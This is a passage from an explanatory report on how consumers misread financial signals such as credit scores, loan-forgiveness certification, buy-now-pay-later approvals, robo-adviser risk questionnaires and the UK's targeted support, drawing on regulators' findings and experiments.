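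The emails seem to have reduced late payments partly by correcting people's opinion of their own credit. In a survey a year into the experiment, about half of the control group knew roughly where their score stood. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who got the emails, and fewer of them overestimated their score. Only 3,511 customers answered, and they had better scores than the rest, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The researchers roughly estimate that better knowledge of the score accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payments. Customers with scores between 600 and 638 responded most to the emails, a range that includes the 620 minimum mortgage lenders often use.

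The score did people some good on a question close to what it measures. It showed customers how risky they looked to lenders, and they paid their bills more punctually. It is harder to say whether they also took it as a guide to how much they could afford to borrow. The emails had no clear effect on card balances or on the share of available credit that people used. Balances might have moved if many customers had treated the score as a borrowing allowance, but extra borrowing by those pleasantly surprised by their score could have been offset by reduced borrowing among those disappointed by it. A moderate reaction would also be hard to detect in the average, because only about one customer in twelve looked at their score because of the emails.

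The survey questions that Homonoff and colleagues report covered what people's score was, what improves a score and general financial knowledge. They did not cover whether people thought a good score meant healthy finances, so even the largest experiment provides no evidence on that belief. The researchers warn that the score is not necessarily an accurate measure of financial health. They could not see income or savings, so they could not rule out that some people protected their score when something else, such as building an emergency fund, would have been more useful.

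The experiment also varied the wording of the emails. Some only explained how to see the score, some added that lenders would use it to judge applications, and some mentioned that other borrowers were improving their finances. People looked at their scores about equally often with each version, and their payments did not clearly differ. Everyone who clicked saw the same page, so the experiment did not test whether a line such as "this score does not measure what you can afford" would change how people read the number.

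### One check passed out of several

Public programmes can produce the same mistake even when no seller profits from it. The US Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme cancels the rest of a federal student loan after the borrower makes 120 monthly payments while working full time in public service. The borrower must have the right type of loan, a qualifying employer and a qualifying repayment plan, and must pay on time and in full.

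Borrowers have to make these choices years before they can apply for forgiveness, so since 2012 the Department of Education has let them request early certification of their employer and loans. According to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, the department encouraged borrowers to do this every year to find out whether their job and payments counted. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ran a campaign called "Certify Your Service", which it presented as a way to help public servants "stay on track".

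The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2018) shows that certification did not guarantee progress toward forgiveness. By April 2018, more than 890,000 borrowers had a certified employer and certified loans, but over 370,000 of them, about 42%, had made no payments that counted toward forgiveness. Some were on the wrong repayment plan or had paused their payments. Others had merged several loans into one, which sets the count back to zero.

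A borrower with the right job, the right loan and a growing count of qualifying payments can still end up with no forgiveness. Payments under the standard ten-year plan qualify, but a borrower who makes all 120 of them has paid off the loan and has no balance left to forgive. To benefit, she has to switch to a plan that ties her payments to her income.

Only 55 people had received forgiveness by April 2018, but applications had opened just eight months earlier, and nobody could have made the required 120 payments before then. The reasons for refusal are more informative than this total. Of the almost 17,000 applications the programme had processed, it refused over 40% because borrowers with the right loans and employer had made too few qualifying payments.

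GAO concluded that many borrowers were confused. It inferred this from the refusals and from interviews with staff at the companies that handle the loans, and did not survey borrowers about what they had believed. Some of the 370,000 may have known that their count was zero, for instance because they had just graduated and payments had not started. The certification process also included a count of qualifying payments, so a careful borrower could have spotted the problem. The closest thing to direct evidence is a set of complaints to the CFPB, which GAO cites, from people who had paid for years believing they were making progress and then learned that they were not eligible. It is unclear whether a certificate had given them that belief.

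It was also hard for borrowers to check their eligibility any other way. Staff at the company that ran the programme could not tell a borrower whether her employer or repayment plan qualified until she sent in the form, and the department had no full list of qualifying employers. So it was natural for borrowers to treat the certificate as the official answer.

In 2018 Congress set aside $700 million for borrowers who had missed out on Public Service Loan Forgiveness only because they were on the wrong repayment plan. The GAO's *Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2019) found that the Department of Education had refused 99% of about 54,000 requests in the first year. In 71% of the refusals, the borrower had not separately applied to the original programme, which she already knew she did not qualify for. Department officials thought that many borrowers had emailed early to hold a place in the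 queue, so not every refusal reflects a misunderstanding. The department's online eligibility tool did not mention the new money, so a borrower it ruled out of the original programme could easily have concluded that she had no other option.

Officials suggested adding a checkbox to the main application so that borrowers could request both reviews at once. They expected it to reduce refusals and estimated it would take about a year to introduce, but GAO did not report any trial of it with borrowers.

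GAO also wanted clearer refusal letters. The existing letters gave a reason and a phone number but did not mention that a borrower could ask for a second review or complain to the department. The resolved complaints that GAO read included eight from borrowers who disputed their payment count, and in six of them the company agreed that the borrower had met the requirements after all.

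## Buy now pay later approvals at the checkout

Buy now pay later (BNPL) providers let shoppers split a purchase into a few instalments, often without interest. The provider decides whether to lend at the checkout, usually within seconds, whereas an eligibility checker only estimates what a lender will decide. Until 15 July 2026, providers of interest-free plans in Britain could approve shoppers without checking whether they could afford the payments.

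### What the provider checks at each step

On a typical plan, a shopper who buys a $100 bike pays $25 at the checkout and $25 on each of three later dates. The table shows what she sees along the way and what the provider can check.

| Step | What the shopper sees | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Four payments of $25" beside the full price | Nothing about a new customer, who has not entered any details yet |
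| Details | A short form for her name, address, phone number and card; Affirm has also asked for annual income, without documents | Who she is, whether she has borrowed from it before and, if it asks a credit reference agency, how she has handled other debts |
| Decision | An approval or a refusal | How likely she is to repay and, where the law requires it, whether she can afford to |
| First payment | Often a quarter of the price | Whether her card works and has enough money or credit behind it |
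| Account page | In some apps, a spending limit for future purchases | Her record of repaying, which can lead it to raise the limit |

In *Risk Perception on Buy-now, Pay-later Platforms*, Brewer and Arber describe companies that predict repayment from details beyond a credit score, such as the jobs on a shopper's LinkedIn profile and the average income in the area where she wants the goods delivered. These details may help predict defaults across thousands of customers, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular shopper has rent due on Friday.

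The shop pays the provider a fee for every purchase, so the provider gains from approving anyone who will probably repay. When a spending limit appears before a shopper has chosen anything, she may also read it the way she would read a credit card limit.

Studies of BNPL users have found that many do not think of it as debt and that many misunderstand its terms. There is much less evidence for a separate belief, that an approval proves they can afford the purchase. A shopper who knows she is borrowing and understands every term may still assume that the provider would have refused her if she couldn't afford it. Someone who never thinks of the plan as credit may have no reason to wonder whether the provider checked what she could afford.

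### Many users do not think of it as debt

The most detailed evidence comes from Which?'s *Buy Now Pay Later*, for which the British consumer organisation interviewed 30 users in September 2021. Most described BNPL as a way to pay or a tool for managing money, but agreed that it was credit when asked directly. Which? put their failure to think of their own purchases as credit down partly to the speed of the process, since they remembered credit cards and mortgages as slow and full of paperwork.

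Brewer and Arber found that many people didn't recognise a buy now pay later (BNPL) purchase as a loan, even when asked directly. In 2022 they recruited 211 Americans and randomly gave each a clickable copy of the Affirm or the Afterpay checkout, in which a shopper bought a pair of Adidas shoes. Only 30% of the Affirm group and 13% of the Afterpay group said afterwards that the shopper had taken out a loan. Neither checkout stated outright that the shopper was taking out a loan. The Affirm group may have done better because one of its screens mentioned interest. Only about 30% of participants had ever used BNPL, and "loan" may sound more formal than "credit", so the results don't necessarily conflict with the British interviews.

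The American organisation Consumer Reports ran a three-day online discussion in January 2023 with 29 buy now pay later (BNPL) users, 14 of them heavy users. Eight worried about what BNPL might do to their credit score, which makes sense only if they saw it as some form of borrowing. But these participants had agreed to write about BNPL for three days and had probably thought about it more than most shoppers.

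### Many users misunderstand the terms

After the simulated purchase, Brewer and Arber asked participants what the shopper had agreed to, without letting them look at the screens again.

| Share who answered correctly | Affirm | Afterpay |
|---|---|---|
| How many payments she agreed to make | 46% | 90% |
| How often she would pay | 59% | 63% |
| What happens if she misses a payment | 12% | 24% |
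| Whether using the service can affect her credit score | 39% | 25% |

The largest gap by far was in the number of payments. Affirm's checkout described a payment of 25% today and three future instalments, and about half its group answered that there were three payments. Afterpay showed a picture with an icon for each of the four payments. A small change in presentation can therefore clear up a misunderstanding about terms. Putting the details behind a link does little, because only one person in the study opened the optional disclosures.

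The authors conclude that providers did not communicate the risks well enough, and the low scores on missed payments support that. However, their statistical tests only compare the two checkouts. The study had no group that applied for a credit card or a bank loan, so it cannot show whether people understand BNPL any worse than other credit. Participants also spent no real money, which gave them less reason to read carefully.

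People with more at stake sometimes read more carefully. In the Which? interviews, users who had no other source of credit tended to study the terms, because they could not afford a surprise fee and did not want to lose access. But a smaller group with low, unpredictable incomes, who used several providers at once, read very little.

### Taking approval as proof of affordability

Which? also found the most direct evidence that people rely on the provider's judgement. Users commonly assumed that lenders ran some kind of affordability check, and some left it to the lender to decide whether they could afford the purchase. One presumed that providers offer BNPL "on the basis that you can pay it back". Several people with poor credit ratings or past debt problems were surprised that they had been able to use it at all. When the interviewers explained that BNPL was unregulated, one participant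 found this frightening but logical, because they had needed to prove what they could afford for a mortgage and a credit card but not for BNPL.

The user who presumed that she could pay it back may have been right in a narrow sense, because the provider probably did expect her to repay. But she was talking about the offer rather than the approval. A pay-later button can appear before the provider knows who the shopper is, so anyone who takes the button as a sign that she can afford the purchase may be relying on a check that has not happened.

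In the Consumer Reports discussion, one participant recalled that Affirm had asked for their annual income and assumed the company used it to work out what they could "actually afford for a limit". Most of the group credited themselves with staying out of trouble, describing budgets, spreadsheets and rules about how many plans to have open. Some of the British users also had rules, such as never committing to more than £40 a month.

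The size of the instalments may also explain why a purchase feels affordable. One Which? participant would not spend £20 but would happily pay £3.50 at a time, comparing it to the price of a coffee. That shopper might have felt the same before the provider approved anything. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to show people the same instalments with and without an approval, then ask whether they could afford the purchase. Brewer and Arber did not ask that question, and Consumer Reports did not set out to study it.

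The thirty interviews show that some people make this inference, but Which? doesn't report how many did, and it recruited a higher proportion of parents and people with recent missed bills than in the general population. The interviews also took place almost five years before British lenders had to check affordability, so some users who say today that a lender must have checked would be right.

### Whether small, separate loans limit borrowing

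BNPL providers told the British regulator that their loans carry a relatively low affordability risk. Their argument has some merit because each loan is usually small and interest-free, ends on a fixed date and needs its own approval, so the provider can refuse the next purchase if the customer falls behind. A credit card holder who pays only the minimum can stay in debt for years. Users in the Which? interviews also compared BNPL with credit cards in this way, and most had only one plan at a time.

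The Consumer Reports discussion is also fairly reassuring. Its researchers looked for people in difficulty and found very few, although 11 of the 29 participants had held four or more loans at once. Four had paid late but within the grace period, and only one had missed a payment. But about half the households earned $100,000 or more, and one man who had overextended himself never missed a payment because his wife covered the shortfall.

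The providers' argument weakens when a customer has several plans at once, because each approval may leave out some of the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shopper has £100 a month left after essentials and that each plan costs her £30 a month. A provider that knows of no other plans would compare £30 with £100 and approve. Four providers could all do this correctly, and she would owe £120 a month. If each could see the earlier plans, the fourth would refuse her:

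£100 − (3 × £30) = £10, which is less than the £30 she would need

In 2022, 63% of American BNPL users had more than one loan open at some point, and 33% had loans open with two or more companies at once, according to CFPB figures cited by Brewer and Arber. The average user took out 9.5 loans that year, up from 8.5 in 2021. PYMNTS's *74% of BNPL Users Choose More Than One Provider* (2026) suggests that using several companies is now normal, though some of those users may have only one plan open at a time.

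Users can lose track of their loans as well. One Consumer Reports participant discovered during the study that she had three Affirm loans open. Another had four orders with different payment schedules, so money was "always taken out".

A provider may not notice that a customer is in difficulty even when it can see all of her payments. One British user in the Which? study struggled to cover the first payment on a plan and put it on a credit card. The purchase was unaffordable, but the provider was paid on time. Eleven of the 29 Americans also paid instalments by credit card at least some of the time. Many did so to earn points or for other strategic reasons, and a provider that sees only a successful card payment cannot tell them apart from people who have run out of cash.

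Brewer and Arber also cite research by deHaan and colleagues, who found that people paid 4.0% more in overdraft charges and 2.3% more in credit card late fees in the year after they started using BNPL. Some may have turned to BNPL because they were already short of money. Even so, separate approvals did not prevent these customers from paying more in fees on their other accounts.

### What changed in Britain on 15 July 2026

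The British buy now pay later (BNPL) market grew from £60 million in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, and about one adult in five used BNPL in the year to May 2024. Throughout that period, providers could offer interest-free instalments without checking whether customers could afford to repay, according to Payment Expert's *BNPL regulation UK* (2026). The FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026) sets out the rules that ended this and uses "deferred payment credit" as the legal name for interest-free BNPL.

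Since 15 July, a lender has had to assess the borrower's creditworthiness, including whether she can afford the payments, before every agreement, even one for less than £50. The rules don't cover plans that began earlier. A shopper who bought shoes on 14 July and a coat on 15 July could see two approved plans in the same app, though the lender was legally required to check affordability only for the coat.

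In practice the difference may have been smaller. The credit reference agency TransUnion, which sells data to lenders, said in *The Financial Conduct Authority start regulating Deferred Payment Credit (DPC)* (2026) that leading BNPL companies had adopted many of the protections well before the deadline. The industry has largely welcomed the change. Vidal (2026) praised it on behalf of the provider Clearpay in *BNPL regulation is proof that industry and regulators can work together successfully*.

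#### What a "proportionate" check covers

The assessment must be proportionate, so lenders can check some customers less closely than others. A lender can skip checking a shopper's income and spending if the loan obviously poses no material affordability risk. It can judge this from its past dealings with her, her credit history and how much of her available credit she is using, and it must keep records that justify the decision.

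The lender has to estimate a shopper's income and spending if there are warning signs. The FCA's examples are recent trouble on her credit file, missed payments to the same lender that she later made up, and several plans with that lender whose combined payments look high. If a shopper has little credit history, the lender may start with small loans and lend more as she repays.

In its cost estimate, the FCA assumed that lenders would make 856 million requests to credit reference agencies over ten years, against about 2.6 billion transactions. That is roughly one request for every three purchases, so many checks could be light, with lenders often relying on information they already held.

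Approving a customer on her repayment record may be sensible if she comfortably repaid three small plans last spring. But if she went without essentials to keep up, the same record gives the lender a reason to skip the income and spending checks that might reveal the problem.

Lenders may also not see what a borrower owes to their competitors. The FCA does not require BNPL lenders to report loans to credit reference agencies, although many report to some of them. A consumer group pointed out to the FCA that borrowers also had no way to see all their BNPL debts in one place, and suggested a dashboard. The FCA let lenders decide how to inform their own customers.

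#### What shoppers learn about the check

Before a shopper agrees, the lender must now give her key information, including the interest rate, the amount she is borrowing, the number, frequency and size of the payments, and what happens if she misses one. Much of this addresses the misunderstandings that Brewer and Arber found. The lender must also tell her whether it will or may consult a credit reference agency.

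The list does not include whether the lender assessed the shopper's income and spending, or what it concluded. The FCA expects lenders to give the information before they finish the assessment, so the notice could hardly include the result. A lender could add a line to the approval message, such as "we have not looked at your income or your bills", but the rules don't require one. A shopper who reads that the lender will check her credit record may easily assume that it has also looked at her budget.

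A few consumer representatives wanted lenders to state that BNPL is a form of credit, and some respondents wanted an extra step to slow the purchase down. Which? had earlier suggested a simple acknowledgement or an electronic signature. The FCA required neither the statement nor the extra step. It let lenders decide how to present the information, but they must draw customers' attention to it and give them time to consider it. One trade association asked whether anyone had tested the proposed rules on consumers, and the FCA reported no test in its reply on those rules.

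Public explanations of the change may have encouraged people to trust the check too much. On the day it took effect, Which?'s *7 things you need to know about new buy now pay later* told shoppers that providers would have to make sure they could afford to repay before approving them. It also said that scrutiny might vary and advised people to consider for themselves whether they could comfortably afford the payments. A reader who remembers only the first point would expect a more thorough check than she gets from a lender that doesn't look at her income and spending.

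#### Early evidence

The FCA expected the rules to reduce BNPL purchases and missed payments, but acknowledged that some refused applicants might turn to more expensive credit. It plans to track how many people fail the assessments and, from 2026, to add questions about access to BNPL to its national survey. Reliable figures on missed payments will take a while to arrive, because lenders with temporary permission do not have to send regular loan-by-loan data until they are fully authorised, and those with full permission have extra time before their first report.

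The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, expects around 2,000 complaints about buy now pay later this financial year. Even if that forecast proved accurate, it would be a poor measure of harm among nearly 11 million users. The FCA expects few people to complain, because the effort is large compared with what they could win.

To find out whether an approval has become better evidence that a borrower can afford the loan, the FCA would need more than the number of refusals. It would need to know how approved borrowers fared in the rest of their finances, including whether they borrowed elsewhere to make the repayments.

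### No equivalent duty in the United States

The federal ability-to-pay rule for American card issuers does not cover the usual interest-free plan in four instalments. In May 2024 the CFPB issued an interpretation of the law that extended some credit card protections to buy now pay later. These protections, which Brewer and Arber describe as covering disclosures, disputed charges and refunds, did not include an affordability check. The bureau withdrew the interpretation in 2025.

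By 2025 Afterpay had changed the final screen of its American checkout to tell shoppers that it might "obtain and use" their consumer reports (credit files). British lenders must now include a similar line in their key information. Americans who read the line learn that the company may look at how they have handled other debts. British shoppers can also infer that the lender had to consider whether the payments would harm them, though it may have done so without looking at their income.

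## Robo-adviser portfolios and the questionnaires behind them

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks a client some questions and then proposes or buys an investment portfolio for her. It aims to recommend something suitable, whereas a lender can approve a purchase without considering whether it suits the customer. A client is therefore right to treat the portfolio as advice, but she can still trust it too much, because it rests on a handful of answers that she might have given differently on another day.

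### From answers to a portfolio

*Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps in robo-advice. The client answers questions about her finances, her goals, how long she will invest and how much risk she thinks she can take. An algorithm puts her in a risk category, and each category has its own portfolio, usually made up of exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Software then restores the mix whenever price movements disturb it. European law regulates how firms assess a client's willingness and capacity to take risk, and how they turn the result into a recommendation.

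The questionnaire below is invented, as are its points and cut-offs.

| Question | The client's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In more than ten years | 20 |
| What is the largest fall in one year that you could accept? | 20% | 10 |
| How long have you been investing? | One to three years | 10 |
| What would you do if your portfolio fell by a fifth? | Wait | 10 |

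A score below 30 leads to a Stable portfolio, 30 to 54 to a Balanced one, and 55 or more to an Aggressive one. This client scores 50 and gets the Balanced portfolio. If she had said she could accept a fall of 30%, she would have earned 15 points for that answer instead of 10, and her total of 55 would have led to the Aggressive portfolio.

The three portfolios are real. A Chinese robo-adviser offers them, with these target mixes.

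| Share of the portfolio | Stable | Balanced | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US shares | 24% | 33% | 47% |
| Chinese government bonds | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Alternative investments | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Money market funds | 6% | 12% | 18% |

If she invests £10,000, changing that one answer puts £1,400 more into shares and takes £2,500 out of government bonds. Someone who could accept a fall of about 25% would have to choose between two equally wrong answers, and that choice would determine her portfolio.

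Adding up points also lets one answer make up for another. If this client could accept a fall of only 10%, she would get 5 points for that answer and 45 in total. She would still get the Balanced portfolio because of the points for her long horizon.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites research showing that robo-advisers translate short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways, so the same answers can lead to different portfolios at different companies. According to *Agentic AI*, the differences are larger than disagreements about investment theory can explain. Human advisers are not obviously better, since they often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

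The answers are also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* reports that people's answers to a single question about risk are only moderately stable over time. It also cites an estimate that, when people are asked about imaginary gambles with their income, errors in answering cause more of the variation in answers than real differences in risk tolerance do.

### How the order of the options changes the answers

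Some of this instability comes from the layout of the questionnaire. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reversing the order of the options changes people's choices.

The first survey, in the autumn of 2020, went to members of the American Association of Individual Investors and received 3,146 replies. About 90% of respondents were over 60, and 92% had invested for more than 20 years. One question asked how far a $100,000 investment could fall in a year before the loss became intolerable. When the list of answers started with the smallest loss, 28% chose the largest, a fall of 40%. When it started with the largest loss, 39% chose that answer. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two lists, so the order alone must have determined the answer of at least one in ten.

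The order of the answers had an even larger effect on how long people said they planned to invest. 35% of people chose the longest period when it came last, and 50% when it came first. The order made no clear difference to answers about age, sex or education.

Yan and colleagues think that people who are unsure of their answer start from the first option they read and do not move far enough away from it. Another explanation is that careless people stop at the first acceptable option, but careless people should finish quickly, and the effect was weaker among those who finished fastest. If Yan and colleagues are right, urging clients to take their time will not help much.

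### The trial with a Chinese robo-adviser

The survey respondents had no money at stake, so the researchers ran a preregistered trial with a Chinese robo-adviser to see whether the effect holds when people do. The company has about 150,000 clients. Its questionnaire has 11 questions and gives a score from 18 to 89, which places each client in one of five categories. The most risk-tolerant category, C5, is for scores of 69 or more.

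The company asked 10,000 existing clients to retake the questionnaire, and 5,818 did. Another 1,323 people took it as new clients, for a total of 7,141. Clients with even account numbers saw the lowest-scoring option first, and those with odd numbers saw the highest-scoring option first.

| Outcome | Lowest-scoring option first | Highest-scoring option first |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who took the questionnaire | 3,542 | 3,599 |
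| Average risk score | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| Clients in the highest category (C5) | 1,697 (48%) | 2,035 (57%) |
| Clients in the lowest category (C1) | 161 (4.5%) | 78 (2.2%) |
| Clients who then bought robo-advised products | 910 (26%) | 836 (23%) |

A difference of 3.3 points matters, even on a 71-point scale, because so many clients are close to the cut-off. Almost a quarter of those with full records scored between 66 and 71, and for them the order of the options could easily decide their category.

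A client who says she prefers a 4% return with no loss of capital scores at most 19, whatever her other answers, and goes into C1, the lowest category. Clients in C1 cannot buy shares through the company. In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues calculate that the order of the options changed access to the stock market for about 2.3% of users.

Some of the scoring is puzzling. The researchers say the original questionnaire listed its options from the lowest score to the highest. By that order, a client with no steady income scored higher than a wage earner, and one who owed money to relatives scored higher than one with no debts. The printed list may not match the scoring on these questions. If it does, the questionnaire counts some signs that a person cannot afford losses as signs that she is willing to take them.

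#### What clients did with their money

The company's report for a C5 client begins with her risk profile, "Aggressive", which is also the name of the riskiest strategy. A C4 client who tries to open an account for that strategy gets a warning, and she cannot buy its riskiest products unless she retakes the questionnaire and reaches C5. The category therefore works as a recommendation and, for some products, as permission to buy.

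The 1,746 clients who bought robo-advised products during the trial put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy if they had seen the highest-scoring options first. That is about $470, or 12% of the average purchase. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6,500 yuan. The effect was similar but less certain among clients who chose their own products.

The comparison covers only buyers, and the order of the options also affected who bought. Clients who saw the highest-scoring options first were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised product. Yan and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't buy because they found the strategies that matched their inflated category too risky. If the most cautious clients dropped out, those who remained were already more willing to take risks, and the 3,280 yuan figure overstates how much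 the order changed any one person's choice.

If this explanation is right, some clients did not treat the category as a final judgment of what suited them. Their doubts protected them from a portfolio that was too risky, but may also have kept them out of a suitable one.

Bohui Zhang (2026), who discussed the paper at the conference, raised several objections in comments that share its title. The company's original order may be biased too, in which case the trial measures the difference between two biased questionnaires and not how far either is from the truth. About half of the participants invested nothing, and the amounts were modest. Banks, insurers and human advisers also use such questionnaires, so the problem may not be specific to robo-advisers.

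His most interesting objection is that a client may have no settled tolerance for risk for the questionnaire to distort. He compared it to asking people the sex of a panda in a picture, where someone who has no idea cannot give a biased answer. But a client with no settled view still bears the losses, and a report that labels her an "Aggressive" investor presents the label as a finding about her when the layout of the form may have decided it.

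Yan and colleagues expect, but have not tested, a stronger effect in the United States, where robo-advisers usually invest automatically once a client finishes the questionnaire. They propose asking about risk tolerance twice, with the riskiest option first in one question and last in the other, and averaging the two answers. Showing each client a random order would not help her, because her score would still come out too high or too low, depending on the order she happened to get.

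### Evidence that following the advice helps

A portfolio based on an imperfect questionnaire can still be better than what the client would have chosen alone. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, tested this in a ten-week experiment in 2022 with people in the UK. Each participant had £50 of experimental money to invest, and the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolio.

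Participants first showed how much risk they were willing to take by choosing one of five lotteries. Of the 742 who began the investment stage, 256 received no advice. Another 242 saw a recommended portfolio each week, based on their choice of lottery, and had to carry it out themselves. For the remaining 244, the robo-adviser carried out the recommendation automatically, but they could override it.

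The market had up to four assets, and each week one of three equally likely outcomes occurred. The table shows what £100 in each asset was worth after one week.

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar to cash | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| B | £280 | £10 | £10 |
| C, from week 4 | £10 | £280 | £10 |
| D, from week 7 | £120 | £120 | £36 |

A mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C turns £100 into £123, £123 or £42, which is better than asset D whatever happens, so nobody should buy D, whatever their taste for risk. D still looks attractive because it makes a profit two times out of three. Any cautious investor is also better off splitting money equally between B and C than holding only one of them.

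| Measure | No advice | Advice only | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from poor choices, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Portfolio adjusted in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| B and C correctly balanced | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Participants entirely in asset A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

The losses in the first row measure how far each portfolio fell short of the best possible one, not money that participants saw disappear. For each portfolio, the researchers calculated the certain sum that a person with the given tolerance for risk would value equally, then subtracted it from the equivalent sum for the best possible portfolio. By this measure, automatic advice was worth almost £7.50 to the average participant.

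Much of the benefit came from not having to act. People who had to carry out the recommendation themselves often didn't, and their portfolios drifted. The automatic version made a good portfolio the default, and most people left it alone. They may have trusted it or just not wanted to interfere, so the results show reliance on the robo-adviser but not necessarily trust in it. One participant emailed the researchers that asset D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would be overruling the robo-adviser.

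The offer of a robo-adviser did not attract more people to the investment stage. About 80% of those invited signed up in each group.

#### How much depends on measuring risk correctly

Lambrecht and colleagues point out that the recommendations were optimal by design. The robo-adviser had the exact odds, which no real one has, and there were no fees. The researchers therefore do not expect gains of the same size in real markets.

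The experiment also used each person's choice of lottery both to produce the advice and to judge the result. If the choice misrepresented someone's tolerance for risk, the experiment would count the wrong portfolio as perfect. The losses in pounds therefore depend on how well the lottery choice measured risk tolerance, but the findings on asset D do not, because D is a bad choice for everyone.

The researchers' formula can be used to estimate how much money a questionnaire that is wrong by one category could cost an investor in this market. Take a person in the second most cautious of the five groups who follows the portfolio meant for the group one step bolder. Over ten weeks she loses the equivalent of about £1.60 compared with correct advice. Correct advice could have gained her only about £0.80 over leaving everything in asset A, so the mistake wipes out the whole benefit and leaves her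 slightly worse off than if she had stayed in asset A. A person who does not mind risk at all and follows the portfolio one step too cautious loses more, about £14. But correct advice would have gained her about £33 over asset A, so she still keeps more than half of the benefit.

Investors often make the mistake of selling assets that have gained value and holding on to those that have lost it. *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2021) reports two earlier laboratory experiments in which this habit was weaker among people who could ask a robo-adviser for help. Here too, the adviser had been programmed to maximise expected profit in an artificial market.

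A client can be fairly confident that a robo-adviser will diversify her investments and keep the mix steady, but less confident that it has put her in the right risk category. The report she receives usually presents the category and the portfolio as a single recommendation.

### What makes people follow the advice or depart from it

Ideally, people would follow a robo-adviser more closely when its advice is better, but the evidence suggests that presentation also matters. *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making* (Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 people tended to rely on the robo-adviser. How much they did so depended on what they learned about its past performance and on whether it framed its advice in terms of gains or losses.

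Past performance is at least relevant to whether the advice is good. But a 70% chance of a gain is the same prospect as a 30% chance of no gain, so a client who relies more on one description is responding to the wording.

*Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) reviewed research on explanations, disclosures and human involvement, drawing its conclusions from seven studies read in full. Performance figures could make a robo-adviser seem more trustworthy, but people could take less of its advice if the figures were hard to process. Involving a human adviser could make people more willing to follow the advice but their decisions less accurate.

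Explanations have a similar weakness. *Agentic AI* concludes that in robo-advice they have served to build trust, but clients' reactions to them have not influenced how the system arrives at its recommendations.

In experiments by Back and colleagues, participants asked a robo-adviser for advice more often when they only had to click a button than when they had to chat with one that behaved like a person. But when they did ask the humanlike one, they were more likely to follow its advice.

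#### Measuring the distance from the recommended portfolio

To study adherence, researchers need a measure of how far people depart from a recommendation. Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, adds up the differences for each type of asset:

distance = |cash − recommended cash| + |bonds − recommended bonds| + |shares − recommended shares|

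Suppose the recommendation is 10% cash, 40% bonds and 50% shares, and a client chooses 20% cash, 40% bonds and 40% shares. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. Moving ten percentage points from one asset to another counts as 20 because it changes both holdings, and the largest possible distance is 200. A distance of zero means the client followed the recommendation exactly. A second measure squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 14 in this example.

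The experiment, from February 2026, had 403 participants from EU countries. Jonaityte randomly varied whether the advice came from a bank or an independent provider and whether a short disclaimer about its limits appeared with it. Participants then set their own portfolio with sliders. After that, they read a rule that gave access to human support either equally to everyone or only to wealthier clients, so the rule could affect how fair they thought the service was but not the portfolios they had chosen.

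In the draft, neither the disclaimer nor the provider's identity had a detectable effect on the distance, and the disclaimer had no detectable effect on participants' trust in the advice. Reserving human support for the wealthy made the service seem much less fair. But the draft's abstract warns that its results are "simulated placeholders", and some figures in the text do not match those in the tables. Jonaityte's entry in the university repository calls the data "pre-final" and does not repeat the warning. Until a final version appears, these results cannot count as evidence of whether disclaimers work.

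The draft also does not show whether the disclaimer improved understanding. It includes no results on what participants understood, and the data do not show whether they noticed or remembered the disclaimer. A participant could have understood that the advice had limits and followed it anyway because she had nothing better to go on.

Every participant received the same recommendation regardless of their circumstances, as with the ready-made suggestions that some investment and pension providers offer to groups of customers. The distance therefore measures adherence, not good judgement. A cautious participant who moved half her shares into bonds would score badly, although she might have made the better decision. A similar measure is more informative in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues, because their recommendations accounted for each person's risk tolerance.

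## Ready-made suggestions mistaken for personal advice

Targeted support is a British service in which a bank, pension company or other authorised firm writes a recommendation for a group of similar customers and sends it to everyone who fits the group. The firm may start from a few facts on its records, whereas a robo-adviser starts from the client's own answers. The firm's message can still mention a customer's savings and name an amount to invest, so she may take it as advice about her own situation.

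In June 2025 the FCA published three online experiments that tested whether extra wording stops people from mistaking ready-made suggestions for personal advice. A fuller explanation improved understanding in both pension experiments but made no clear difference in the investment one. In one pension experiment, it also made people more willing to do what the firm suggested.

### Suitable for the group, unsuitable for some members

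Targeted support fills a gap between two older services. Regulated advice gives a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, but only about 9% of UK adults had taken it for pensions or investments in the year before a 2024 survey. Free guidance, such as the public service MoneyHelper provides, explains the choices without recommending one.

To offer the new service, a firm works out which customers might benefit, such as those who keep a lot of cash. It groups them by a few facts and writes a suggestion for each group. Before sending a suggestion, it checks that the customer belongs in the group.

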